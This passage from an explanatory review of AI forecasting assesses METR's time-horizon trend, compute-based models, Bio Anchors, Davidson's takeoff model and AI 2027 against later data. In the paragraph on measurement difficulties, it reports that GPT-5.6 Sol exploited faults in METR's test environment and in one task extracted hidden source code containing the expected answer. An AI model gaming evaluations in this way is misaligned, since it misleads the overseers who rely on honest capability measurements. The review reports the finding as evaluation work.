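ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and growth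 would have been even faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### Which doubling time to extend

Forecasters also have to choose which years to fit. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Poleg reports a later fit to 26 systems, with a doubling time of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark, found a doubling about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026, although it used language models to estimate how long the tasks would take humans.

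Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a week after METR published its table, so it offers a small out-of-sample test of these rates. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the three METR rates give forecasts of about 414, 471 and 565 minutes. The measured value was higher than all three, but its interval is wide enough to include them, so a single new system at the top of METR's range could not show which rate was right.

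In mid-January 2026, Cotra published a forecast for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

Since then, measurement has become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could already do most of the tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was treated. The system had exploited faults in the test environment more often than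 any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. The time horizon, meaning the length of tasks that AI systems can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

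If a work week means 40 hours, the horizon is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast. The 207-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reached only 8.4 hours by the date of the update. The miss is still in the same direction, but its size is hard to judge because METR used new tasks, and most of the human times for them are estimates. Even in the previous suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

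### What the minutes measure

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 critique concerns the vertical axis of METR's chart. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and divided the tasks' 79 families of related problems into five groups. They fitted each statistical model on four groups and scored it on the fifth, so a model could not do well just because it had been fitted to similar tasks.

They scored the predictions in twelve ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Their flexible curve, on which tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, scored better than the straight line in all twelve. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the GPT-4 generation. The two curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch can't explain why the trend has been too low since February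 2025, when the horizon had already reached an hour.

It also has little effect on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each system, similar to the a in METR's formula, without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. METR's chart can thus be read as showing ability that rises steadily with time, though the minutes in the middle of the chart are less trustworthy than the slope.

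Task length also leaves out some of what makes a task hard. If it captured everything and the runs were independent, a system should get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so systems tend to consistently succeed or consistently fail at a particular task. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, found unexplained patterns in the errors of METR's original fit. A model that treated each task as a chain of steps that must all succeed removed the pattern across AI systems but not the one across tasks.

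This matters more as the tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relation between task length and difficulty on current tasks to continue on much longer ones. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a month, the horizon could jump with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, real progress would look like stagnation.

Longer tasks of the same kind also wouldn't show how well AI systems do other kinds of work. METR's original tasks have answers that software can check. The November update includes some tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

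OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on the company's own research in October, its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The 50% horizon on that work was therefore rising quickly, but it was still no more than a few hours, far below a work week. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts based on METR's chart and real work is widening. A forecast of the horizon on METR's tasks can be accurate and still badly overstate what AI systems do in a workplace.

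### A model in which compute sets the pace

The omission charge by Whitfill and colleagues accepts METR's measure and concerns what makes it grow. In their model, the horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by a factor A for the quality of the algorithms:

H = F(A·C)

The product A·C is called effective compute. An algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles A. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E:

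growth rate of A = k·E^λ/A^β

More experimental compute speeds up progress, while the term A^β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The argument then has four steps.

1. Suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute raises the horizon by γ%. The growth rate of H is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
2. The growth rate of A settles down only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. In that state, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. With compute growing as fast as it has been, Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to take months.
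3. If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate g. The horizon then grows at γ·(1 + λ/β)·g.
4. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so γ must have been constant as well. If it stays constant, horizon growth will remain proportional to compute growth.

With the values Whitfill and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95, the multiplier on g is 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles about every 206 days. This is very close to METR's trend, but the match is partly luck because the estimates of γ and λ/β are both rough. If compute doubles every year, the horizon doubles about every 413 days.

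The historical data in this argument support only the claim that γ was constant. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute drives the trend, since their model includes no other possible driver.

### What the Llama and Qwen comparison tests

The model implies that the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of training compute among systems trained with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

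Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. After allowing for those levels, compute explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The flattening at the top may have occurred because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest version with too little data for its size. They therefore replaced each system's actual compute with the amount that a system with an ideal balance of size and data would have needed to reach the same training loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

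A curve that flattens fitted slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. If returns diminish, a compute slowdown would delay progress more, because each further gain in the horizon would need more compute than the last. The projected delay for one-week tasks would grow from two years to seven.

These results are reasonable evidence that training compute raises the horizon when algorithms stay the same. They don't test the other part of the model, in which experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. That part accounts for nearly half of the multiplier.

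### Research labour

The main version of the model leaves out research labour, which amounts to assuming that a shortage of researchers, human or AI, never holds progress back. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and they describe it as contestable.

In an appendix, the paper lets labour and compute substitute for each other, with a weight of 0.67 on labour. OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. If that continues while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, so the paper concludes that adding staff changes little.

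That conclusion depends on labour growing slowly. If compute has been quadrupling each year, their equation implies that research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to cancel out a halving of compute growth. No company can hire that fast, but AI systems that do research could supply labour on that scale. Some AI timeline models calculate this feedback.

Some evidence already suggests that labour matters. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If compute were the only bottleneck, that trade would leave them much worse off. The figure comes from a survey, though, and researchers may value agents partly because agents reduce the compute wasted on badly prepared experiments.

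METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. METR thought that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. It had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the study most relevant to the compute model.

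Defenders of the model have two good replies. First, AI systems that do research need compute themselves, so a slowdown in compute would also limit how many of them a company could run. Second, if an experiment needs a fixed amount of compute no matter how many researchers design it, extra labour soon stops helping. The appendix assumes that labour can always replace some compute, and the dispute is largely about whether that is true.

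### OpenAI's spending plan as an input

The dates in the paper also depend on an assumption about the future path of compute. Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's projected spending up to 2030 from a September 2025 news report. They converted dollars into computation by assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its usual rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. This slowdown postpones one-month tasks at 50% reliability to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

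These delays are extremely sensitive to when the slowdown starts. Suppose the plain trend would reach a milestone 18 months after the slowdown begins, and the horizon then grows at a quarter of its old pace. The remaining 18 months of progress take six years, a delay of four and a half years. If the company revises its plan and the slowdown begins a year later, only six months of progress remain, which take two years, and the delay shrinks to one and a half years.

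Any later report of OpenAI's compute plans could therefore move the 2033 date by years in either direction, but it would not show whether horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues published a web calculator that converts any path of spending or compute into a path for the horizon, which makes input correction easy. An evaluator should use actual compute rather than spending where possible, because spending may rise when chips cost more or when a company adds capacity for serving customers, which their compute series leaves out.

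### A miss in the opposite direction

Critics who pointed to the missing compute term expected METR's trend to be too high. So far it has been too low, but this does not refute their objection, which is about what happens when compute growth slows. In their scenario, that happens only around 2028. Until then, their model's forecasts are almost the same as METR's, so they have also been too low by about the same amount.

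The miss suggests that both models lack something. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, is a plausible candidate. Newsroom America credits it with driving gains in coding and mathematics. If developers expanded this kind of training from a small base, it could have grown much faster than their total compute for a while, but its growth would have to slow once it took up a large share of the total. AI-driven research is another candidate, and its growth could instead keep speeding up. The record since February 2025 can't distinguish between them.

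The faster growth also weakens the 2033 forecast. A working month is about 167 hours, which is roughly two doublings from a 40-hour horizon. Even if the doubling time went back to 207 days in November 2026, the horizon would reach a month around January 2028. At 110 days per doubling, it would get there in July 2027. Either way, it would arrive before the projected slowdown could delay it much. The proportional relation between compute and the horizon may be correct, but the 2033 example now looks out of date. The 40-hour starting point is also uncertain, for the reasons already given.

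### Drivers that rose together

Spending paid for both compute and researchers, and the researchers used the compute to find better algorithms, so the effects of these drivers are hard to separate. The table shows how several explanations of past progress, all consistent with a 207-day doubling, lead to different forecasts. It assumes that compute has quadrupled each year and will now only double each year. Quadrupling is at the low end of the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute that Whitfill and colleagues cite.

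| What drove past growth | New doubling time | Growth of the horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to compute | 207 days | 11.5-fold |
| Compute, plus algorithms that improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute | 280 days | 6.1-fold |
| Compute, plus algorithms that depend on compute and staff | 376 days | 3.8-fold |
| Compute alone, directly and through algorithms | 414 days | 3.4-fold |

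Whitfill and colleagues estimated the rate of 3.5 for algorithms themselves, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. They subtracted the growth of compute from the growth of effective compute implied by the horizon data, so any error in the assumed effect of compute causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

A real slowdown would help, but not quickly. After two years, METR could probably tell the first row from the last, but it could not tell the last two rows apart, because its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone covers a fourfold range. The comparison would be more informative if only one developer slowed down, because a change in the test tasks would affect every developer equally.

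Comparing developers at a single date rules out the passage of time as an explanation for their differences in capability. But those with the most compute also tend to attract the best researchers, and they learn from one another's publications. A cleaner test would be to train one system with the algorithms of 2023 and the compute of 2026, and another with the algorithms of 2026 and the compute of 2023. This would separate the effects of compute and algorithms directly, though the results might not hold at other scales, because some algorithms may only help in large systems.

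To separate the effect of compute from that of labour, a company could randomly assign some research teams less compute and others fewer AI agents, then compare their progress after several months. In a survey question, OpenAI asked researchers to imagine almost exactly this trade. Spending is the easiest driver to separate from compute, because the two diverge whenever chip prices change.

Only the developers can run most of these experiments, and they also hold the records of how they divide compute between training, experiments and customers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as scientists test climate models, including by comparing predictions with outcomes. To test models based on compute, these institutions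 would need the developers' records. Without them, an evaluator can score the horizon forecast but cannot check whether an error came from the compute path or from the assumed effect of compute.

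## AI timeline models tested on their inputs and their record

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the length of tasks that AI systems can finish, which METR can measure again as new systems appear. Timeline models use similar inputs to forecast a single event, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work people can. Because that event has not happened, evaluators cannot score the forecast date, but they can check the inputs, the fit to past data and what the model implied for years that have passed.

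### Bio Anchors and its critics

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It works in four steps.

1. Take the compute that went into training the largest AI system of the time. For GPT-3, this was about 10²³ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra took several guesses from biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and gave each a weight.
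3. Project the growth of effective compute from trends in spending, the price of computation and the quality of algorithms.
4. Find the year in which the available amount reaches the required amount.

The Bio Anchors forecast had a median year of about 2050. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the later AI 2027 scenario, reviewed the forecast and its critics in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Many critics objected to the biological guesses, one of which counted the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

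Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the model left out the most important driver. He expected a new paradigm for building AI, so different that nobody could represent it as a more efficient use of compute. He said this omission would make the forecast too late, because if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Most people in the field now expect an earlier date, but Alexander attributes this to existing methods improving faster than Cotra assumed. The nearest thing to a new paradigm was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which do much more computation before they answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to count. Arguably it does count, because these models improved without the usual increase in training compute, which is what Bio Anchors measures. The record cannot settle the question because there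 is no agreed definition of a paradigm.

A blogger known as Nostalgebraist objected instead that the elaborate model depended on just one or two parameters. He mainly criticized the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, which has held up so far. But he also pointed out how little evidence supported the forecast of algorithmic progress, and that forecast turned out to be the model's weak point.

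Cotra had based that forecast mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match the 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower gain of about 30% a year for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on improving a narrow benchmark but not on a task that no system can yet do. Cotra said this was the least researched part of the model.

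Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was an easy one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the gain for leading systems at about threefold a year. In the terms used for climate models, Bio Anchors included the right driver, algorithmic progress, but assumed the wrong path for it.

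### Checking the corrected growth rate

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He added investment that responds to progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research. He deliberately left out new paradigms, so his model does not address Yudkowsky's objection. The model forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040.

Davidson already had reason to expect faster algorithmic progress. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he cited a newer estimate that the compute needed for the image task halved every 10 months, and thought progress was "if anything faster" for language models.

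John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). According to Crox, the original model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch's data implied about 12-fold. Alexander discusses the same correction but gives 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold. Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the growth of physical compute in Epoch's data, so using it for the old models' effective compute may be a mistake.

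Division suggests which figure is closer. Alexander describes Bio Anchors as a matter of crossing twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from 2020.

| Growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cross twelve | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 1.08 | 11 | 2031 |

Growth of 2.5-fold gives Cotra's median date, while 3.6-fold growth gives one eight years too early. The calculation ignores changes in the growth rate, but it supports Crox's figure.

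The choice affects how much of the error can be attributed to algorithmic progress. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold multiplies annual growth by 2.3. Measured in orders of magnitude, that explains about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only about half of the gap between 2.5 and 12. Alexander's conclusion that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about everything else therefore depends on the doubtful figure.

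Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. Crox's report shows that those numbers alone do not produce that date.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth figures | Late 2034 |
| A lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The headline of about 2030 is a mean across scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035.

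Only the changes to the growth figures correct an input. The training requirement is a parameter, which Crox lowered from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox reasoned that AI systems in 2024 had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate perhaps 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% would take a millionfold increase in effective compute.

Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence, but the choice of percentage matters little. Starting from 1% instead raises the requirement only to 5 × 10³², which adds less than five months at the new growth rate. The millionfold gap matters much more. Davidson based it on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. If the true gap were a billionfold, the extra three orders of magnitude would add almost three years, even with 12-fold annual growth.

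### Agreement with opinion

Crox's corrected date can't be checked against a measured outcome, as the corrected climate projections were. Alexander notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes", which means only that many people in the field now expect a similar date.

This agreement is weak evidence because the opinions and the correction share a source. People shortened their timelines after watching spending grow and algorithms improve faster than expected, and Crox entered much the same facts into the model. If everyone has misjudged how much effective compute AGI requires, both the model and the opinions will be wrong.

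Analysts can measure some inputs more independently of the outcome than others. They can estimate physical compute from chips and data centres without looking at what AI systems can do. But researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new system needs to match an old one's performance, so it is partly a measure of the outcome. The choice of test can also change the estimate tenfold.

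The correction shows that Cotra's structure need not imply a date around 2050, and it gives new predictions to check. For example, Crox expected the revenue of leading AI companies to grow three- to tenfold in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and that of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion a year later. This rise of about 4.8-fold is within the predicted range, though the range was wide.

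### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over coding in March 2027 and become superintelligent within the year. AI 2027 bases its timing partly on two models. Both forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

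The simpler model extends METR's trend, using the horizon at 80% reliability. It starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The authors gave roughly equal weight to an exponential version, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and a faster one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the faster version, n doublings take

45·(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. Two of the forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 working months and Eli Lifland chose 10 years.

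| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Making the requirement 80 times as strict delays the date by 28 months in the exponential version but by only 8 months in the faster one. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of curve. These figures leave out the further acceleration from AI-driven research that was added to both versions.

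The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He pointed out that the faster curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

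The forecasters replied that nobody should change only the starting horizon, because how hard the next doubling is depends on what AI systems can already do. They argued that a system with a tiny horizon would be much further back on the curve, where doublings take longer. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond experiment, but it doesn't show that doublings get easier or that 10% is the right rate.

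The authors argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI will ever exist, the trend must eventually rise faster than any exponential. They add that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need little more to manage a two-year one. titotal thinks the opposite is more likely for language models, because their training data contain many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

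The argument from infinity gives some support to eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show when it would start. Lifland's intuition is that acceleration becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. He acknowledges that the chosen curve is too aggressive at shorter horizons, the only ones for which the modellers had data.

### Running AI 2027's model backwards

titotal also tested what the model implied about the past. It included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research on algorithms, rising from 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 for a superhuman coder in Lifland's version. When titotal ran the equations backwards, the multiplier fell below 1 in earlier years. Progress in 2025 would then have been about 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI assistance. But Jurkovic had put the benefit from AI tools at only 3% to 30%. With this error, the faster curve fitted METR's earlier data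 poorly.

This test is better evidence than the backward runs of World3. The multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, so a value below 1 would mean the weak AI systems of 2022 were slowing research.

The authors traced the problem to a programming mistake. For the point halfway to a superhuman coder, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.1. They meant to average only the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.9. The correction moved the median date by nine months and made the faster curve fit past horizons much better, but the exponential version fitted the earliest systems worse. They conceded that the good fit was partly luck, because they had not run this test before publishing.

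After the authors addressed all the errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. They described this as normal for a young field and argued that a flawed model is still better than intuition alone. That may be true, but a forecast that moved by more than two years after others checked the code had much too narrow a margin of error.

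titotal's broader point was that METR's 11 data points could not identify the right curve. He drew six that arguably fitted, some of them by ignoring points that a forecaster might find reasons to drop.

| Curve | 80% horizon reaches 1.5 months |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 |
| The doubling time of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 |
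| A gently accelerating curve | Mid-2029 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 |
| An S-shaped curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never |

Later data have ruled out the first two. In November 2026 the best systems had a 50% horizon of roughly a working week, and the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's long-run exponential has so far risen more slowly than the measured horizons. The remaining three are hard to tell apart because METR changed its tasks during that period.

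The authors preferred their second model. It estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR, and then added the time needed to close several further gaps. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation did not use it. The authors had entered their own dates, using the curve only as a guide, so testing the curve would not have tested the forecast.

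Their dates can be checked directly, however. Jurkovic thought the most likely time for a score of 1.5 was mid to late 2025. Epoch gives a best score of 1.13 for the end of that year, though that score covers only five of the seven problems and METR had not tested some of the strongest systems.

### Adding the bottlenecks in research

titotal listed many drivers that the AI 2027 models omitted, including data, regulation, investment and the supply of talented researchers. But he did not recommend adding them. He thought the models already had too many parameters for so few data, the same trade-off that Castle and colleagues describe for economic forecasts.

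In December 2025 the authors nevertheless published a larger model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They had concluded that the old one ignored two important limits on research. It treated labour as the only input to better algorithms, although researchers also need compute for experiments. It also did not properly account for ideas becoming harder to find.

The second omission had a large effect. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the same doubling eventually makes algorithms only about 1.9 times as good as they would otherwise have been, and then progress returns to its earlier rate. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the total gain equals about seven months of progress. Progress stays faster only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

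With Lifland's central values, the expected date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the faster version of the old model to December 2031. The authors break down this five-year delay as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI-driven research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Compute for experiments becomes an input | 1 year |
| Slower future growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
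| Other parameters, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Most of the delay comes from rethinking the model, which the authors say changed their views more than new evidence did. A critic who complained in April 2025 that the model's date was too early because it ignored research bottlenecks would have been right, but this doesn't show that the new date is accurate.

The new model also divides research into coding and "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments well. Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends mainly on how quickly the AI systems' research taste improves, and there is no established way to measure that.

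The model still has several acknowledged omissions. It assumes that the supply of training data keeps pace with algorithms. Lifland thinks that treating data more realistically would probably make the predicted dates a little later. Kannegieter, a reviewer of Davidson's model, had offered five arguments for later dates. In the discussion that followed, *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he doubted that AI-written text could make up for a shortage of good data, because it might not represent the real world accurately.

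The model also leaves out AI systems that design chips, build hardware or automate the wider economy. Including them would mainly speed up progress after AI has automated coding. The two omissions therefore have opposite effects, but at different stages, so they won't simply cancel out.

Lifland adjusts the model's forecast by hand to account for the factors it leaves out. The model gives him a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding, and he moves it to mid-2032. His 90th percentile is 2085. He made a similar adjustment in 2025, when his personal median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the second model's was December 2028. He now considers 2030 more accurate, so by his own judgment the adjustment improved the forecast, but it has not yet been tested against an outcome.

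The shape of the horizon curve still matters as much as any of these omissions. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, gets 2029 for automated coding from the model. If he replaces the faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential, the date becomes 2034. An exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030.

### Predictions for 2025, by model and by survey

AI 2027 contained many dated predictions, so it could be checked more directly. In early 2026 its authors graded the predictions for 2025. They compared each quantity's growth with the scenario and found that, overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but often fail in ordinary use.

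The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, so the authors averaged within categories first. A simple average over all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors had a good reason for their choice, since compute forecasts are weak evidence of what AI systems can do. They were grading their own work, but the method they chose gave the less flattering result.

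If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation assumes that the scenario is wrong only about speed. The grades provide little evidence for that assumption, because the most controversial part of the scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research, had barely begun in 2025.

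Human forecasts offer a comparison. Epoch AI reviewed survey predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Quantity | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
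| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was open, so some respondents based their forecasts on lower scores. The starting revenue figure was also out of date, but Epoch calculates that a correct one would have raised a typical forecast only to about $19 billion.

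The survey's median forecast beat a forecast of "no change" on everything except public concern. It was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two, while AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred. These results show that a reasonable one-year forecast of benchmark scores does not require an elaborate model, but not that people forecast better than models, because the survey and the scenario covered different quantities.

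Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Cotra, whose 2020 model now looks decades too slow to most of the field, came third. A good record over one year is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the following ten years. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how well those scores measure progress towards AGI.

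### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The feedback that Davidson added to Bio Anchors has become the most important disputed driver in these models. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that impressive AI systems attract investment, which pays for more compute, and that AI systems also do some of the research themselves. By Alexander's figures, these additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

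Alexander doubts that this feedback explains why progress has outpaced Bio Anchors so far, because the feedback had hardly started. In Crox's version of the model, most of its effect comes near the end, when algorithms become more than a million times as efficient in the two years around full automation. The record therefore contains little information about how strong the feedback is, just as the British M1 data contained little about the missing interest rate.

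Recent estimates of how much AI speeds up research vary widely, partly because they measure different things. AI 2027 pooled six people's estimates for early 2025 and got a gain in research speed of about 9%. Anthropic's researchers have since reported that AI more than doubles their productivity, but METR found in an experiment that people consistently overestimated how much AI tools had helped them. METR used AI capabilities rather than self-reports to estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled.

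Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the pace of capabilities progress. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.67 in research, as in the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues, and algorithms initially improve in proportion to research input. Doubling productivity then makes algorithms improve 2^0.67, or about 1.6, times as fast. If algorithms improve threefold and effective compute grows 12-fold each year, algorithms account for about 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so effective compute would grow only about 26% faster.

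By the same calculation, AI alone would have to raise productivity nearly sixfold to double the growth of effective compute. A pace 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's interval, would require a 2.2-fold rise in productivity. METR's central estimate therefore implies a very large contribution from AI, unless another cause, such as more reinforcement learning, produced part of the acceleration. A different weight on labour would change these figures considerably, and no one has measured that weight well.

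Even a reliable measurement of today's speed-up would not show whether the speed-up reinforces itself. In the AI Futures model, that depends on whether better research taste makes the next improvement come sooner, even without extra compute. With the model's central values it does not, because each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

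Kokotajlo would prefer to base forecasts on repeated experiments, perhaps every six months, that measure how much AI speeds up coding. The results would show whether AI's contribution was growing as it does in the model, well before anyone could check the predicted date of AGI. But they would cover only coding, and the model's fastest scenarios depend mainly on research taste.

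## Forecasts of harm from AI

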